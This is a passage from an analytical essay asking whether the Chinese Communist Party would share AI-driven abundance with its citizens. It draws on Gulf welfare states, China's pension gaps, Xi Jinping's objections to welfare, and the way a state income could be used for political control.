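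Saudi Arabia's social opening came after oil prices had fallen by more than half from their mid-2014 level, when the government wanted more citizens in private jobs, so abundance should not get the credit. Women's participation in the labor force rose from under a fifth in 2017 to over a third in 2022. The government also became less generous in some ways, tripling value-added tax to 15% in 2020 and ending a monthly cost-of-living allowance for state employees. Saudi women gained some freedoms when the economy needed them more, which is what we would expect from the intelligence curse.

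The treatment of migrant workers fits that theory less well. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the UAE's population, about two thirds of Kuwait's and two fifths of Saudi Arabia's. They do most of the private sector's work, and the Gulf economies would collapse without them, yet they have far fewer rights and benefits than citizens. Their right to stay usually depends on an employer, and those who strike risk deportation. Their importance as a group has given them little protection because each worker is easy to replace and the government can send any of them home. Citizens receive a share of the wealth because they belong to the political community, even though their work matters less.

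In an AI economy, machines would do the work that migrants do in the Gulf, and Chinese citizens might hope to be treated as Gulf citizens are. But a trillion yuan would give each Emirati citizen about a million yuan and each Chinese citizen only 700, so the Gulf cases support the argument from cheap generosity only if AI makes China far richer per person than it is now.

### Xi's case against welfare

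In an August 2021 speech, published in English as *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (2022), Xi Jinping said that even with "more substantial financial resources" China should not go overboard with social security and had to avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". That December, in a speech translated as *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China's Development* (2022), he said that some Latin American countries had used high welfare to support "lazy people" until it overwhelmed their finances. He also warned that benefits, once raised, cannot be lowered. According to Bloomberg's *Xi's AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026), he feared that cash handouts during the pandemic would set a precedent that could backfire on the Party.

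AI wealth would resolve the worry about cost. It might also weaken the worry that benefits are hard to cut, because that worry depends on people being able to resist. In February 2023, for example, crowds of retirees protested in Wuhan after the city reduced payments into their medical accounts. A Party that no longer feared such protests could try a generous benefit and withdraw it if leaders changed their minds. AI wealth would not affect Xi's belief that unearned income makes people idle, because that belief does not depend on what the country can afford.

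### A broad but thin safety net

China's social insurance reaches most people but gives many of them very little. At the end of 2025, 1.33 billion people had basic medical insurance and 1.08 billion belonged to a pension scheme. Only 249 million had unemployment insurance, about a third of the number of employed people, and 39 million received the minimum living allowance for the poor. ChinaTalk reports that the system excludes gig workers, the self-employed and rural residents from many benefits and mostly reinforces existing divisions instead of redistributing income.

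Pensions show this most clearly. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, puts the average monthly pension in 2025 at 3,498 yuan for retired urban employees and 287 yuan for people in the scheme for other residents, most of whom are rural. The gap is twelvefold partly because urban employees and their employers paid in much more. But neither group is still expected to work, so current usefulness can't explain why only the retired urban employees get enough to live on.

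In March 2026 the government announced it would raise the minimum rural pension by 20 yuan a month, or less than $3. The Star's *A rare debate about inequality* (2026) reports that the increase drew unusual criticism from lawmakers, at the same meeting where the government promised more military spending and an effort to dominate AI. The minimum is now 163 yuan a month, and with the same 20-yuan increase every year, it would take about 42 years to reach 1,000.

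Influential people have argued for more generous benefits. The East is Read's *David Daokui Li calls for 1.25 trillion yuan pension increase* describes a proposal that would cost 0.9% of 2025 GDP. *Liu Shijin Makes a Forceful Case for Raising Rural Pensions*, from the same newsletter, reports a former senior official's view that weak demand is the root of China's economic trouble and that raising rural incomes would help fix it. The newsletter's *Meng Xiaosu* reports that Meng wants to pay farmers from the returns on state-owned capital because, he argues, the state owes them a debt. The government has been transferring 10% of the shares in state firms to social security funds since 2017, but an expert at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called the resulting dividends "a drop in the bucket".

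Even so, Pekingnology's *China's Farmers' Pensions and the Politics of Waiting* (2026) finds that neither the annual government report nor the new five-year plan pointed toward a substantial increase in these pensions. This is the best evidence against the argument that the Party will be generous when generosity is cheap. For less than 1% of GDP, the Party could greatly improve the lives of around 180 million elderly people and benefit the economy, but it has chosen to wait. However, the cost of 1.25 trillion yuan is over 3% of government revenue, and public finances are already badly in deficit, so the Party has an excuse that it would lose if it were much richer.

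### The debate over cash and basic income

Economists in China can discuss basic income publicly. In June 2026 Cai Fang, an economist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote about AI and jobs on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's main school for senior officials. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) reports that he proposed pensions for all older people, whether or not they had paid in. He also suggested using ideas from universal basic income to strengthen the minimum living allowance. These proposals are much more cautious than paying everyone, but they move away from the principle that people must earn what they get.

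Official policy still relies on work. *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions* (Alice Li, 2026) describes a five-year blueprint from July that would expand the middle-income group through training and collective wage bargaining. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the State Council's October plan, which also aims to keep people in work. State newspapers have promoted labeling data for AI models and training industrial robots as promising new jobs, according to *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026).

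These policies make sense while AI is replacing some workers and others are still scarce. They would provide little income if labor's share of national income fell to 5 percent. The Party would then have to abandon Xi's principle, leave many people poor, or create jobs the economy did not need. The Gulf monarchies created such jobs, and the Party might do the same, because a salary can look like a reward for work even when the work is unnecessary.

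### Poverty reduction and common prosperity

The Party's record on poverty is much better than its record on pensions. The World Bank estimates that nearly 800 million people in China have escaped extreme poverty since the late 1970s. Most escaped through growth, as farmers produced more and moved into better-paid jobs, so the fall in poverty is weak evidence of how the Party would treat people whose labor it did not need.

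The campaign against rural poverty between 2013 and 2020 is more relevant. The government says it spent about 1.6 trillion yuan and lifted 99 million people above its poverty line, or around 16,000 yuan per person. Many lived in remote villages and had little economic or political influence. Fear or expected profit alone can't easily explain spending on them, though leaders also wanted a historic achievement. Rural incomes in the counties the campaign covered were still rising in 2025, by 6.5% after inflation, compared with 5.0% for incomes nationally.

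Common prosperity, Xi's program for sharing wealth more widely, has achieved less. Kewalramani notes in *Can Xi Jinping Achieve 'Common Prosperity'?* that the August 2021 meeting where Xi set out the program also gave a purpose to the crackdown on private business already under way. Xi called for trials of a property tax, but the government postponed wider trials in 2022. He also promised that income gaps would gradually narrow by the end of 2025. The richest fifth had 10.3 times the income of the poorest fifth in 2021 and 10.2 times in 2025. The ratio of urban to rural income fell more, from 2.50 to 2.31.

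Xi defended the program by arguing that higher incomes and better education would make workers more productive and strengthen the foundations of the Party's rule. AI would undermine the productivity argument, but leaders would still have a political reason for the program as long as they thought that poverty could endanger them, and perhaps for longer if they believe in socialism.

### Would the Party share more than the United States?

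In the comments on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person argues that China has kept its capitalists under control and would probably share AI wealth more equally than the United States, where growth has mostly enriched the people at the top. A reply disagrees, citing Xi's dislike of welfare, his preference for subsidizing industry over helping consumers, and the repression in Xinjiang. It adds that American voters could change their government's policy, even to something close to socialism, if AI took their jobs.

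*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on a related forum, prompted a similar exchange. A commenter suggests that the Party, still nominally communist, might actually introduce communism once machines could supply everyone, but admits that it might keep the benefits for itself. The post's writer tentatively expects the Party to share the benefits even with people who are no longer useful, but worries that only democracy would protect those people's interests. The writer would be more surprised if the United States left its people in severe poverty than if China did.

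*China won't win the AI race* proposes judging countries by how they distribute the abundance they already have, and concludes that the United States would probably not share fairly. China does no better on that test. Its official Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all), was about 0.47 in 2022. The OECD's figure for the United States is around 0.4, although the methods differ. During the pandemic the US government sent most adults up to $3,200 in cash, while China made no comparable national payment.

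The Party's leaders could share AI wealth more easily than an American president could, because no billionaire or legislature could stop them, while a president would have to persuade Congress. But Americans could vote out a government that refused to share, and Chinese citizens would have to hope that their leaders changed their minds. That makes China's outcome harder to predict, and I can find no good reason to expect it to be more equal than America's.

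### What the Party would still ration

Abundance could also threaten one of the ways the Party keeps control. Yang argues that the Party keeps prizes such as university places, city residence and promotions scarce, which gives people who hope to win them a reason to support the system. The chance of a prize seems to have shaped what people believed after the university entrance exam resumed in the late 1970s. High-school graduates young enough to take it believed more strongly that competition was fair and hard work paid off than those a few years older who had missed it.

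Someone whose guaranteed income was generous enough to live well without a degree or a city residence permit would have less reason to please the officials who control these prizes. If Yang is right, the Party has a reason to give people less than it can afford.

But some things would stay scarce no matter how much the economy produced. The Politburo has 24 members however rich the country is, and the two most famous universities can admit only a tiny fraction of the 13 million people who take the entrance exam each year. State jobs are already scarce in this way. About 3.7 million people qualified to compete for 38,100 national civil service posts starting in 2026, or about 98 for each post. Under abundance, the Party could ration status, homes in the best cities, foreign travel and access to the most powerful AI models. It could also keep ordinary goods scarce on purpose, although people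 might resent this if they knew machines could easily make more.

Rationing would also affect elites. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that Xi could build support among new AI elites whose success depends on him, which would give him more freedom in dealing with established elites. One of his closest allies already heads the Party commission that oversees science and technology. An entrepreneur who needed Xi's approval to get computing power would have a reason to stay loyal, however rich they were.

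### Living on the state's money

State income would make people easier to punish. Someone who loses a private job for attending a protest may find another employer, but someone who loses a state income has no other source to replace it. Suppose the state provides 20% of a family's income and the police identify one protester in five. If the penalty is a year without state payments, attending a protest costs the family 4% of a year's income on average. If the state provides 90% and AI identifies nine protesters in ten, the average cost rises to 81% of a year's income.

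Governments already use benefits this way. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), Jennifer Pan argues that Chinese local governments have given the minimum living allowance to people they consider a threat, such as former prisoners, partly because the payments give officials a reason to keep visiting them. In the Gulf, losing citizenship can mean losing a state job, housing and the right to stay. The UAE stripped seven Islamist activists of citizenship in 2011. Kuwait had revoked the citizenship of about 37,000 people by May 2025, in a campaign that began after the emir suspended parliament. Most were women who had become citizens through marriage, and the government said they could keep their social benefits.

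Cutting off a family's whole income would be visibly cruel and might cause more protest. A payment system run by AI could punish people more subtly by taking 10% from one month's payment or delaying it by a week, and officials could call this a technical fault. People who thought this could happen might avoid trouble without being threatened. Still, dependence does not guarantee obedience. Most Kuwaitis depended on state salaries in 2011, and some stormed parliament that year.

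The form of the payment would affect how easily the government could withdraw it. Trammell and Ho compare basic income with a state investment fund and with giving people their own shares in companies. Shareholders can receive dividends without going through the state and vote on how a company behaves. Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme version in which each citizen could shut down some of the machines, much as a worker can go on strike.

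Owning shares would help Chinese citizens less than it would help people in countries with independent courts, because the Party could seize the shares or tell the company not to pay dividends. Still, taking property from hundreds of millions of owners would be harder than changing a line in the budget. The version with a switch would protect citizens best, so the Party would be very unlikely to allow it.

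### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

AI abundance would lower the share of national income needed for food, clothing, medicine, education and basic housing. I think a very rich Party would probably provide most of these, since only leaders almost completely indifferent to their people would refuse when the cost was under 4% of national income. The pension debate is a reason to expect the Party to provide them late, unequally and with conditions.

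Leaders could also find it easier to grant some personal freedoms. If the economy did not need everyone to work, they would lose an economic reason to object to young people "lying flat" or spending all day on video games. But they might still disapprove, and their greater wealth would make them better able to act on that disapproval. Saudi Arabia's leaders lifted social restrictions when this suited their plans, while China's leaders have recently added new ones.

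The same reasoning doesn't apply to political freedom, because the main obstacle is the Party's risk of losing power rather than a lack of money. Releasing political prisoners and closing censorship offices would save the Party money today. AI wealth would give leaders more to lose if they lost power. AI might reduce that risk if it made the regime secure, but greater national wealth alone would not.

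Political freedom would also give people influence over every other benefit. With a free press and the right to organize, they could demand larger payments or resist cuts. A Party that wanted to decide for itself how generous to be would have a reason to deny them those rights, however much money it gave them.
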